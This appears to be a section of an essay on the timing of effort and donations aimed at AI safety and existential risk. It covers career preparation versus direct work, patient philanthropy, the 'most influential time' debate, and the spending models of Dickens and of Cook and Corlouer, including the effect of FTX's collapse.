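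### When one job does both

The table assumes that people do nothing useful while they prepare, which is often false. A doctoral student can spend most of her time on safety research, and a junior researcher contributes to experiments while learning to design them. If she does a share *s* of her normal output during the *L* years, the investment pays when

*M* > *s* + (1 − *s*) × 2^(*L*/*m*).

At *s* = 0.5, she needs half the gain. With a five-year median, a five-year doctorate on an unrelated subject must double her output, but if she spends half of it on useful safety research, it needs to raise her output by 50%. If a job in the field taught her as much as full-time training and let her do as much good as usual, *s* would be 1 and she would face no dilemma.

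This is why someone who can get a job in the field should usually take it, unless the training offers something she can't learn there. The job also leaves her better placed if forecasts change, which matters because the window may close without warning. If the engineer's timelines shorten while she is working at a safety research group, she is already where she wants to be. A student halfway through an unrelated doctorate can leave, but she will have gained little from her time there.

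Still, many people face a choice between preparing and helping. Some can't get a job in the field yet, so their alternative to training is the job they already have rather than direct work. Others want a post that requires a credential, such as a professorship. Jobs also differ in what they teach. A small organisation in a hurry may give a newcomer the same simple task for two years, with no one experienced to learn from. A job at a company that builds advanced AI may teach more, but 80,000 Hours warns that some roles that build career capital could do harm, for example by advancing AI capabilities.

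A job can also be a poor investment if it is too specialised. An engineer who spends two years testing one company's chatbot may do useful work immediately but be left with skills that nobody needs once AI systems work differently. By Ord's reasoning, people who expect a long wait should prefer skills useful against many possible threats. Jess Whittlestone, whose story Todd tells in his book, studied philosophy and worked on evidence-based policy before moving to AI. She later headed AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her earlier job had taught her how to influence policy, a skill she could use on whichever problem she chose.

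Organisations face the same choice between flexibility and focus. When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, it gave up some of the breadth that had let its readers work on many problems. *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* calls the change a "bet" that may not pay off, and says that people with different AI timelines, or more faith in the old strategy, might disagree with it.

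### The advice twelve years on

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett brought Ord's essay back to the attention of readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. He asked whether the community had divided its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise, and its own size and cohesion. He also polled readers on whether the community should have put more into its own growth and less into research over that period.

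The comments under *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* were few and mostly sympathetic to growth. Mjreard was reluctant to be very confident because the past decade had been a marked success. But he thought the community still had less talent and power than big problems require, and that it had several times drained energy and resources from things that were growing well. Ulf Graf suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which he credited with getting Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said she answered as she did largely because she thinks people who expect AI very soon dominate the discussion more than their arguments justify.

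Three short comments aren't enough to answer the question, and none includes an estimate of how many researchers another decade of faster growth would have produced. The poll also treats growth and research as alternatives, although early research may have helped attract people.

Todd's career illustrates the difficulty. In 2016 he published advice that it was a good time to work on AI, but he kept building the effective altruism movement. That work suited his skills, and a community that cares about doing good in general can switch to whichever cause turns out to matter most, which is Ord's argument for flexible resources. Todd now says he almost wishes he had followed his own advice, because many of the people who did are in senior positions at safety organisations and in government. For them, early direct work was also a good form of self-improvement, but people who tried it and left are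 harder to find, so these successes may not be typical.

How we judge the decade also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Ord's median estimate is now 2038, which is 24 years after he wrote the essay and close to the 25 to 35 years he assumed. If it arrives then, half the time has gone, and a community following his advice should by now be moving people from growth into direct work. If it arrives in 2029, a student recruited in 2024 who began a five-year doctorate will finish just as the window closes.

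## When it is still better to defer for decades or longer

Investment income alone rarely justifies waiting for an AI deadline, but some donors intend to wait for generations. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *patient longtermism* describes their position, patient philanthropy, as the view that altruists should invest their money now and donate it later.

The basic arithmetic supports a long delay. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return is one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, its share of that economy also becomes seven times as large. If civilisation might last for billions of years, a donor who waits two centuries misses almost none of the future they hope to improve.

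### Saving while others spend

The economist Philip Trammell adds an argument about other donors. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he analyses what happens when a patient and an impatient funder pay for the same thing. Most people are impatient in the sense that they have some pure time preference, giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. In a survey that Trammell cites, 44% of 377 donors in the effective altruism community reported no such preference, while 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

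He starts with someone spending alone. Let *r* be the interest rate, δ the yearly rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ a measure of how steeply returns diminish within each period (γ = 1 means logarithmic returns). The best plan is to spend a constant fraction of the remaining fund each year:

α = (*r*γ − *r* + δ)/γ.

With logarithmic returns, α equals δ, so a funder who discounts at 5% spends 5% a year. A funder who doesn't discount has no best plan, because she could improve on any spending schedule by delaying it. If returns diminish more slowly, with γ = 0.5 and an interest rate of 5%, she spends only if her discount rate is above 2.5%. If they diminish faster, with γ = 2 at the same interest rate, she spends 2.5% a year even without discounting.

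Suppose there is also a much larger, impatient funder who discounts at 8%. With logarithmic returns and 5% interest, he spends 8% of his fund each year, so both the fund and his spending shrink by 3% a year. After fifty years his spending is 22% of what it was at first, and an extra dollar does about 4.5 times as much good. The patient funder's dollar has meanwhile grown to twelve, so she does about 55 times as much good by waiting as she would have done by spending it at the start.

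Trammell finds that the impatient funder ends up paying for everything up to some date and the patient funder for everything after it. Suppose the impatient funder discounts at 8% and the patient one at 1%, and each commits to a schedule at the start. If the patient funder has a tenth of the total money, she spends nothing for about 54 years. If she has half, she waits about 27 years. If they can respond to each other as they go, the impatient funder has an advantage, because he can spend even faster and leave her to cover the later years.

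Trammell is therefore wary of laws that force charitable funds to pay out. American donors held almost $150 billion in donor-advised funds, which hold money set aside for charity that donors can distribute whenever they like. In 2021 two US senators introduced a bill that would have required faster spending. Trammell calculates that for an unusually patient funder with a tiny share of a cause's money, a minimum spending rate would be almost as bad as having the whole fund confiscated.

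Waiting can still be better when the window may close. In the example, the benefit of waiting grows by 8% a year, so a closing rate above 8% cancels it if the impatient funder ignores the risk of closure. If he takes that risk into account, he spends even faster, which makes later funding scarcer. The patient funder should then wait, whatever the closing rate.

That conclusion depends heavily on Trammell's assumption that each funder's total budget is fixed from the start and that no new funders arrive as the impatient one runs out of money. If new donors make total spending on the problem grow by 10% a year, an extra dollar loses about 10% of its value annually, and 5% interest doesn't make up for it. The patient funder should then give now even if the window will never close. The argument for deferring is strongest for causes whose present donors are likely to run out of money or leave,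 and weak for a field like AI safety if money is still flowing into it.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* makes a related argument about giving to poor people. Its toy model uses logarithmic utility, so a dollar does less good as the recipients become richer. For small gifts, waiting does more good if the donor's investments grow faster than the recipients' incomes.

### Knowledge that arrives anyway

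A dollar may also do more good later because people will know better how to use it. MacAskill points out that a well-educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms. He knew nothing of most of the risks we now worry about and held moral views we would find appalling. We would be glad if he had saved his money for us. MacAskill expects later generations to think the same of us, because we still have no good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits and we have little skill at forecasting more than a few years ahead.

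The comparison is less convincing for recent decades. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, noted that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed the possibility of AGI long before 1990, and that people in the early twentieth century already feared engineered plagues. He thought 1960 might have been a much better time than 2019 for one more altruist to reduce such risks, because founding a field does far more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. MacAskill accepted that he was probably wrong to say nobody could have known about these risks a few decades ago. In his later paper, he still favours the present over 1970 but says the case is less clear-cut.

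Hoeijmakers distinguishes two kinds of learning, and only the exogenous kind, which happens whatever the donor does, is a reason to save money for later. Hoeijmakers, whom Aird quotes in his survey for Convergence Analysis, includes in this kind moral progress, new charitable programmes that other people invent, and results that take time, such as those of a long experiment or of research that must be done in a certain order.

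A donor who saves to give later relies on other people to keep producing knowledge in the meantime. This is reasonable in medicine, where thousands of laboratories will continue without her, but riskier in a field with few funders. If every donor waits to learn which AI safety methods work, nobody will pay for the experiments needed to find out.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice until more information arrives and can be used. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that someone who only compares average costs and benefits will be too quick to make such a choice. For example, a developer who floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back after learning that it was worth more than the electricity, while leaving the valley alone keeps both choices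 open.

Suppose a funder is considering a campaign for a law that would permanently commit a country to one method of controlling AI. There is an even chance that the method works and the law does 3 units of good, or that it backfires and the law does 1 unit of harm. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. If she waits a year and learns whether the method works, she campaigns only if it does, and her expected result is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If she waits and learns nothing, she will still want to campaign, and her expected result is still 1. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

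This assumes that she can still campaign next year. If the window closes first, doing nothing will have been as irreversible as passing the law. If the chance of the window closing by then is *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 1.5.

| Chance that the window closes within the year | Act now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One in three | 1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
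| One in two | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

So she should wait for the information only if the chance of the window closing is below one in three. In MacAskill's example, the present donor has a 60% chance of choosing well and a future one has an 80% chance, so the limit is one in four.

She may also be able to act to keep both choices open. Suppose the window is 50% likely to close, but for 0.1 units she can get legislators to postpone the vote, which lowers the chance to 10%. She then expects 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.25, which is better than either campaigning or doing nothing. Someone who values waiting for information should therefore be willing to give up something for a delay, provided the delay itself does little harm.

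### Are we living at the most influential time?

MacAskill gives a more general reason to doubt that now is the time to spend. Civilisation might last for many centuries, and only one of them can be the most influential, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were ours.

In his 2019 post he assumed roughly a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts for a trillion years, which alone gives an expected million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a one-in-a-million chance. Counting only the first tenth of history raises this to 1 in 100,000. These figures are priors, meaning probabilities before considering specific evidence about our time. The 2020 paper applies the same principle to people. Someone who knows only that she is one of Scotland's 5.4 million people should think she has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest.

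Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. One measure of strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. MacAskill estimated that a well-run medical trial with a just-significant result has a factor of around 3, and noted that statisticians call 100 "decisive". To him, the case for a coming AI takeover or a peak in extinction risk seemed to consist of informal arguments, with no data and generally no extrapolated trends.

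He also estimated the probability another way. Suppose one century in a hundred would seem the most influential to the people living in it even though it wasn't, as the time of the Reformation or the world wars might have. The evidence then has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to no more than 1 in 1,000. He settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%, but said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

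He set the bar so high because of the worries about bias described earlier. If a dealer turns over a whole deck in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, he thought, someone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history has probably made a mistake. His paper gives an ancient example of how important the present can seem to the people living in it. The Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to crush the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

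### The dispute over the prior

Toby Ord agreed that no evidence could meet MacAskill's standard, but thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one group's values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the chance that a given century contains the decisive event should fall as we look further ahead.

Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, by which an event that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. He preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule. Ordinary evidence could then easily raise it above 10%.

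MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person would have had to think it 50% likely that she was the strongest person there would ever be, even if she knew that billions were to follow. The rule's answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first factories. The two men were also estimating different things. A lock-in could happen this century without anybody being able to influence it, in which case ours would not be the most influential time.

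In response, Ord said he would apply the rule only to events that rule out later ones, not to strength. He objected that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. But he admitted that his own rule awkwardly implies that a decisive event would almost certainly have happened already. In his paper, MacAskill dismisses Ord's proposal as "a red herring". Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds important ambiguities in his definition of influence.

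Each prior has an implausible consequence, so neither is a good basis for a donor's closing rate. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that a donor doesn't need to compare the present with a time a million years away, because she can't send money that far. MacAskill agreed, but still thought it unlikely that people now have more influence than anyone will in the next thousand years. The present is unusual in having fast growth and a small population confined to one planet, but he thought those conditions could last for centuries.

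MacAskill also says in a footnote that a yearly risk of extinction or lock-in belongs in the discount rate, separately from influence. A donor could agree with everything he says about influence and still spend soon because she thinks that risk is high.

### Would later people recognise the moment?

Saving for a critical time is useful only if somebody notices when it arrives. Lewis doubted that anyone would, since history may never provide enough evidence to tell. Every alarm, even the real one, might look like it was probably false.

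He suggested acting on weak signals. Suppose an average decade has a one-in-a-million chance of being critical, but current evidence puts this decade's chance at 1%. If nobody expects another signal this strong for a thousand years, perhaps people should drop everything and work on the present danger. This decade would account for about 99% of the millennium's total chance of a critical decade, even though the signal is 99% likely to be a false alarm.

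MacAskill accepted the logic but not the example. He found it hard to imagine giving this decade a 1% chance while being confident that each of the next 99 had far less. If they all had a 1% chance, this decade would account for only a hundredth of the total chance, and spending everything now would leave nothing for the other 99. He favoured having some people work for the present and others for the distant future.

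They disagree mainly about how often alarms sound. A fund that expects an alarm every generation should keep most of its money each time, while a fund that expects only one in a thousand years should spend heavily when it comes. For AI, there may be no clearer signal to wait for. In a passage that Aird quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that people's uncertainty about how far away AGI is would stay about the same until very near the end. A donor who plans to act only when she is sure could easily miss the window.

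### What MacAskill changed his mind about

In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill what he now thought of his old scepticism. MacAskill said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion.

His first reason was the track record of two ways of forecasting. He had formerly relied on long-run trends and on how unlikely it was that he lived at a special time. He later compared this approach informally with predictions based on how particular things work, and thought people using the second approach had done consistently better on the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept score more formally, and noted that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) did not share many of his new views.

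The evidence about AI had also improved. Researchers could now measure how fast computing power and algorithms were advancing, and models were doing well on tests of AI research. This answered one of his main objections from 2019, that the case rested on informal arguments. He added that the next five to ten years were special because companies were turning AI from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once.

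In that answer he changed how much he trusted the specific evidence, but he gave no new probability that ours is the most influential time and did not adopt Ord's prior. He also did not conclude that all money should be spent at once, and in 2026 he was advising donors to save until an intelligence explosion. By his own timelines, that would be a wait of years rather than the centuries his earlier argument allowed.

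### Can money keep its purpose for a century?

Trammell argues, in a passage Aird quotes, that the general risk that governments will seize assets or tax them heavily is no reason to avoid long-term investing, because investors demand a higher return to compensate for it. A historical case against patience would have to show that the risk increases with the size of the fund. Shulman expected it would, since a foundation owning half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes. Market returns also don't compensate for a risk that applies only to charitable funds, such as a law that forces them to spend.

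Even a small uncompensated risk adds up. If a fund has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, it has a 13% chance of surviving 200 years. At a 5% return, this risk reduces average growth from MacAskill's 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. That is still enormous, but nearly all of it comes from the few funds that survive.

Value drift is harder to quantify. Aird compares a chain of successors to the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. If trustees hand over every 25 years and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the fund's purpose, the chance that the purpose survives 200 years is 43%. A strict charter could improve those odds, but it would also make it harder for trustees to use what people have learned since, which was much of the reason for waiting. A donor who expects later generations to understand morality better may welcome some drift, but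 a Victorian who only wanted Victorian values to prevail would have done better to spend the money himself.

The best-known test of long deferral is Benjamin Franklin's bequest. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, and asked the cities to keep part of the money invested for 200 years. Both funds lasted the full term and together grew to several million dollars. But the loans to tradesmen dwindled long before then, and the managers found other uses for the money. This is only one case, and people remember it partly because it succeeded.

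### How likely the window must be to stay open

By the break-even rule, a long wait is worthwhile if the chance that the window is still open at the end exceeds 1/G. Growth compounds, so the required chance can be small.

| Net growth per year | Chance needed after 50 years | Chance needed after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 14% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.7% |

Halstead gave an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by 2035. If its arrival would close a donor's window, but the window would stay open for all of a fifty-year wait if it hasn't arrived by 2035, the donor breaks even by waiting with net growth of only 3.2% a year. A long deferral can therefore be worthwhile despite a very high chance of closure, if there is a reasonable chance that the window never closes. A window with a constant closing rate of 13% a year would have almost no chance of being open in fifty years.

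Deferring is better only if investments grow enough in the futures where the window stays open. If there is an even chance that advanced AI arrives, makes investors rich and closes the window, and an even chance that it doesn't arrive, the window stays open and investments grow by 2% a year, waiting fifty years is worth 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35 times as much as acting now. The size of the AI profits doesn't affect this result. A donor who uses the average return over both futures will overestimate the value of waiting.

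A fund that can support whatever problem is most pressing later is less likely to miss its opportunity than one restricted to AI safety. If researchers solve AI safety, the general fund can move to something else. Only a catastrophe or a lock-in that ends all influence would make the general fund worthless. MacAskill reports that Ord put the total risk of such an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned AI. Spread evenly over the century, the total risk is less than 0.2% a year, although the AI risk could come much sooner.

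Shulman adds that savings are a kind of insurance against other donors disappearing. They work well if a large foundation loses interest in a cause, but badly in a nuclear war, which would probably destroy the savings as well.

A general fund may still be a poor choice if today's best opportunity is much better than later ones. Suppose that a dollar spent on AI safety now does ten times as much good as a dollar spent later on the problems left after AI. With net growth of 3% and a closing rate of 0.5% a year, the donor would have to wait about 92 years to break even.

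## How fast to spend a fund when the deadline is uncertain

Diminishing returns give a large foundation a reason to spend some of its money now and some later. It still has to decide how much to spend each year without knowing how many years it has left to act.

### A fund with two chances to spend

Suppose a foundation can spend its fund in two periods. As in the earlier example of a large funder, the good it does in each period is the square root of what it spends. Whatever it saves doubles before the second period, but there is a chance *p* that the window closes in between. If it spends a share *x* of the fund first, the good it can expect to do is

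√*x* + (1 − *p*) × √(2(1 − *x*)).

At the best *x*, the last dollar does as much good in one period as in the other. An extra dollar spent in the first period adds 1/(2√*x*). An extra dollar saved adds (1 − *p*)/√(2(1 − *x*)) on average, allowing for both the doubling and the chance of closure. Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives

*x* = 1/(1 + 2(1 − *p*)²).

The table compares this with a case where returns are constant and a case where they diminish more steeply, so that doubling the spending in a period adds only 23% to the good it does.

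| Chance that the window closes | Share to spend first, constant returns | Share to spend first, square root | Share to spend first, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 43% |
| 10% | 0% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | any share | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 88% |

The forecast matters less when returns diminish more steeply. With constant returns, a small change in the forecast around the break-even point of 50% can reverse the plan. With square-root returns, raising *p* from 45% to 55% increases the first share only from 62% to 71%.

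The foundation also loses little by being somewhat wrong about *p*. If *p* is really 50%, but the foundation assumes the window can't close and spends only a third of its money at first, it does 6% less good than it would with the best plan. Spending everything at once would do 18% less good than the best plan.

### Dickens's 2021 model

Real funders can spend in many periods, and they don't know how much work success will take. In 2021 Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, built a model of AI safety funding that includes this second uncertainty.

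He treats all AI safety donors as one fund. Once a decade for two centuries, they choose how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and the amount of research needed to make it friendly is also unknown. If the donors have funded enough research by then, the AGI is friendly; otherwise, everyone dies. Both the date and the amount of research needed follow log-normal distributions, in which a value above twice the median is as likely as one below half of it, and much larger values remain possible.

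The donors want both to survive and to have money left. If the AGI is friendly, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money, which they can spend on whatever good things exist by then. If it is unfriendly, they get nothing. Each dollar spent on research therefore makes survival more likely but leaves less to spend afterwards.

If the median date for AGI is about 2050, which Dickens took from surveys, the best plan in this model is to invest and spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade. Within a few decades of the median date, the best rate is about 30% of the fund per decade, or 3% a year, and it falls again if that date passes without AGI. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If it is a hundred years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1%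 a year. Dickens found no case in which the best rate was above 5%.

Dickens wanted to check whether the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending still held after accounting for compound growth. It did, though he didn't expect the exact figures to be right.

### Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrived at much higher rates. Their model also has a single funder, but this one divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

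Three equations describe how the funder's money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change each year. With the central guesses filled in, they are:

- change in *M* = *rM* − *a* − *b*
- change in *R* = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- change in *I* = *c* × *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Here *r* is the growth rate of unspent money, *a* is the year's spending on research and *b* is the year's spending on influence. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce the diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's new research, and doubling the influence budget adds only 15% to new influence.

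The stocks of research and influence both shrink over time. Research slowly becomes irrelevant as AI methods change. Influence has a half-life of less than three years, because a company that listens to the funder today may fall behind its rivals. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, which is why *I* appears with a positive exponent. But *c* falls as other groups compete for the same companies' attention. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

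A further formula combines research and influence into a single number, preparedness (*S*). The two can partly replace each other, but a funder with a great deal of research and no influence is still badly prepared. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given level of preparedness follows the S-shaped logistic curve discussed earlier:

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

*S*₀ is the preparedness needed for even odds, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

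∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*. In other words, the model multiplies the chance that AGI comes in each year by the chance that people are ready for it, and adds up the results. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Money left over after AGI counts for nothing.

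The funder starts in 2022 with $4 billion. This table gives the average share of its money it should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6% or 8% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

The last row has several figures because Cook and Corlouer contradict themselves. For a hard problem with a 2050 median, they give a rate of about 6.5% in one passage, about 5% in another and 9% in a third. With any of these figures, the rate is highest for a hard problem with an early deadline and lowest for a hard problem with a later one.

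The S-shaped curve probably explains why difficulty has opposite effects at different dates. On a hard problem, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the curve. It can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part if the deadline is decades away, but it can't wait if only eight years remain.

A funder could spend at these rates and still see the fund grow. Cook and Corlouer assumed that unspent money would grow by 20% a year at first, because new donors were joining, and that this growth would gradually fall to 8.5%. Growth would average about 14% a year up to 2030, so a funder spending 12% a year would have more money in 2030 than in 2022.

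Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence. On a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better with a median deadline of 2030, 15% better with 2040 and 12% better with 2050. On a hard problem with a median deadline of 2050, it did less than 2% better. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain raises a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. They are modest for the same reason that the two-period foundation lost little by being somewhat wrong. Cook and Corlouer call the figures lower bounds, although elsewhere they put the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%.

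### What a late warning is worth

Cook and Corlouer tested how much a funder would gain from a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI was about to arrive, which would let it spend its remaining money in time. With six months' notice, if the funder managed to spend 10% of its money, the result was 36% better than with no warning. With a year's notice and 20% of the money spent, it was 56% better.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is not reliable. The model assumes that last-minute spending has very poor returns, and uses an exponent of 0.05 for research in that period instead of 0.3. An early reader noticed that this makes the relative value of late spending depend on the unit of money. With a budget of $100 million, the lower exponent gives about a third of the value that the higher one gives if money is counted in millions (100^0.05 versus 100^0.3), but a hundredth if it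 is counted in dollars. The spending rates in the table don't have this problem, because they are for a funder who spends nothing after a warning.

The prospect of a warning also raised the best spending rate before the warning came, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. In the two-period example, it lowers early spending. Suppose that *p* is 50%, and that a warning would let the foundation spend all its savings just before the window closed, though they would not have doubled. The foundation should then spend 41% in the first period instead of 67%. The S-shaped curve may explain the difference, because the research a funder buys early does more good if late spending will move the funder closer to the steep part.

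In practice, the value of a warning depends on how quickly funders can turn money into work. A funder may first have to sell shares in a private company or investigate dozens of applicants, and by then the most useful research may be possible only inside the AI companies. Funders can at least shorten their own part of the delay. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant that its staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. The grant is for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and the institute will still need much longer than 12 days to hire anyone.

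### When to save and when to hurry

With most inputs, a funder who expected AGI soon did best by spending soon. Cook and Corlouer found exceptions in both directions.

In one case, the median date for AGI is 2030, but the funder should still save in case AGI comes later. The chance of success if AGI came immediately was only 0.1%, so early spending was nearly hopeless, but a few decades of saving could reach the steep part of the curve. This result also required other catastrophes to be unlikely, since the savings would have to last, and influence to be either unimportant or slow to become more expensive.

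In the opposite exception, the funder should spend heavily straight away even though the median is 2050. This happens when research can't make up for a lack of influence and influence is either short-lived or rapidly becoming more expensive. A funder who expects companies and governments to crowd into AI policy soon might buy influence while it is cheap and accept that much of it will be gone by 2050. A high risk of other catastrophes also favours spending sooner.

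### Why the two models disagree

Dickens's donors spend 5% a year with a median deadline ten years away, while Cook and Corlouer's funder spends 25% to 35% a year with a median deadline eight years away. The two-year difference in timelines can't explain that gap. For comparison, a lone funder with logarithmic returns in Trammell's model spends at its discount rate, so it would spend about 9% a year if the window had a constant chance of closing each year and the median deadline were eight years away.

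Dickens gives value to leftover money, while Cook and Corlouer don't. In an earlier draft, Dickens didn't either, and his donors cared only about avoiding extinction. Their best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. He thought this draft made the question trivial, since donors who can spend money on only one thing should obviously spend a lot on it, so he added a value for leftover money.

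Suppose donors have $10 billion, and spending all of it on research gives a 50% chance of survival. Each time they halve the spending, the chance falls by five percentage points. Donors who care only about survival should spend everything. If they instead maximise the chance of survival times the logarithm of the money left, in billions of dollars, they should spend about 26%.

The unit matters here too. If the same donors count their money in millions instead of billions, the best share is about 57%. The objective gives extinction a value of zero, which is also the logarithm of one. Counting in billions therefore treats a future with only $1 billion left as no better than extinction, and counting in millions does the same for $1 million. Anyone who uses an objective like Dickens's has to decide how little money left would be as bad as extinction, and that choice can double the budget.

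Leftover money isn't the whole explanation. Cook and Corlouer built a second model in which leftovers are again worthless. In it, the funder has a stock of money, skills, people and trust that grows by 40% a year at first. The funder can turn this stock into direct work, which loses about 40% of its usefulness each year. With a 2030 median, the funder should convert 5% to 10% of the stock annually. With later medians, it should convert no more than about 3%, which is close to what Dickens found. Fast growth and short-lived results are therefore enough to produce low rates. Some of the gap between the two main models also comes from how they define spending, since paying to train researchers counts as spending in Cook and Corlouer's first model and as growth in their second.

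The models also differ in how quickly money can buy research. Dickens assumes that donors can buy any amount of research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting through a decade in which AGI doesn't arrive. In the other model, a year with ten times the usual research budget produces only twice as much research, so the funder has to spread its spending over many years, which means starting early.

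### How far to trust the models

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and said he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". For some inputs, his 90% range is so wide that it includes opposite effects. For example, more research might make further research cheaper by splitting the problem into parts, or more expensive because new researchers have more to learn first.

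Neither model does much to account for research funded by others. Cook and Corlouer thought this was probably their biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The funder's schedule hardly matters if universities and AI companies will do most of the work, and leaving them out does no harm if they will do little. The models are least reliable between these extremes, where AI safety seems to be now that AI companies are moving more of their staff to it.

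Both models also take the date of AGI as given. A funder could delay AGI by paying for a successful campaign to slow AI down, but neither model includes this benefit. Cook and Corlouer thought that donors had too little influence over early AGI dates for this to change their results much. Donors' lack of influence is less obvious after the pauses of 2026, although companies and governments decide on pauses and it is hard to say how much donors contributed.

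In both models, spending also can't do harm, and an extra million always buys at least a little more research. But a real foundation that tripled its budget in a year might fund projects that damage the field's reputation, or use up the time of its best grant-makers.

In late November 2022, Cook added a test in which he repeatedly drew nearly all the inputs at random, rather than using a single guess for each, and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. With one rate until 2030 and another afterwards, the best pair was about 8% and then 6%. He used few samples, and allowing for a late warning probably lowered these rates. Still, they are far below the 12% to 30% in the main table for medium difficulty and a median of 2030 or 2040, and they are probably a better guide for someone who doesn't know which row or column applies.

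### The fortune that vanished

The most serious error was in an input that looked like a fact, the wealth of the effective altruism community. Cook and Corlouer put it at $32.3 billion. That included $17 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, based on Forbes's estimate of his fortune on 6 October 2022. Their essay appeared on 24 October. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, which wiped out his fortune.

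They had estimated that at least $4 billion of the total was meant for AI safety. If that part shrank in proportion to the total, about $1.9 billion was left, and a budget set at 12% of the original amount was now 25% of what remained. They had also calculated that the community's wealth had grown by 21% a year from $10 billion in 2015, but without Bankman-Fried it had grown to only $15.3 billion, or by about 6% a year.

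Both corrections point to slower spending, because in the tests a funder with less money, or with slower growth, should spend a smaller share of it. Halving the starting money made the outcome 31% worse. In most of the cases tested, that loss was larger than the gain from following the best schedule, so the funding forecast mattered at least as much as the schedule.

The lesson applies mainly to other funders who were counting on Bankman-Fried's money. It doesn't imply that his foundation should have spent more slowly. A fund that might disappear has its own closing rate, which is a reason to spend it sooner, although a bankruptcy court can sometimes reclaim recent gifts.

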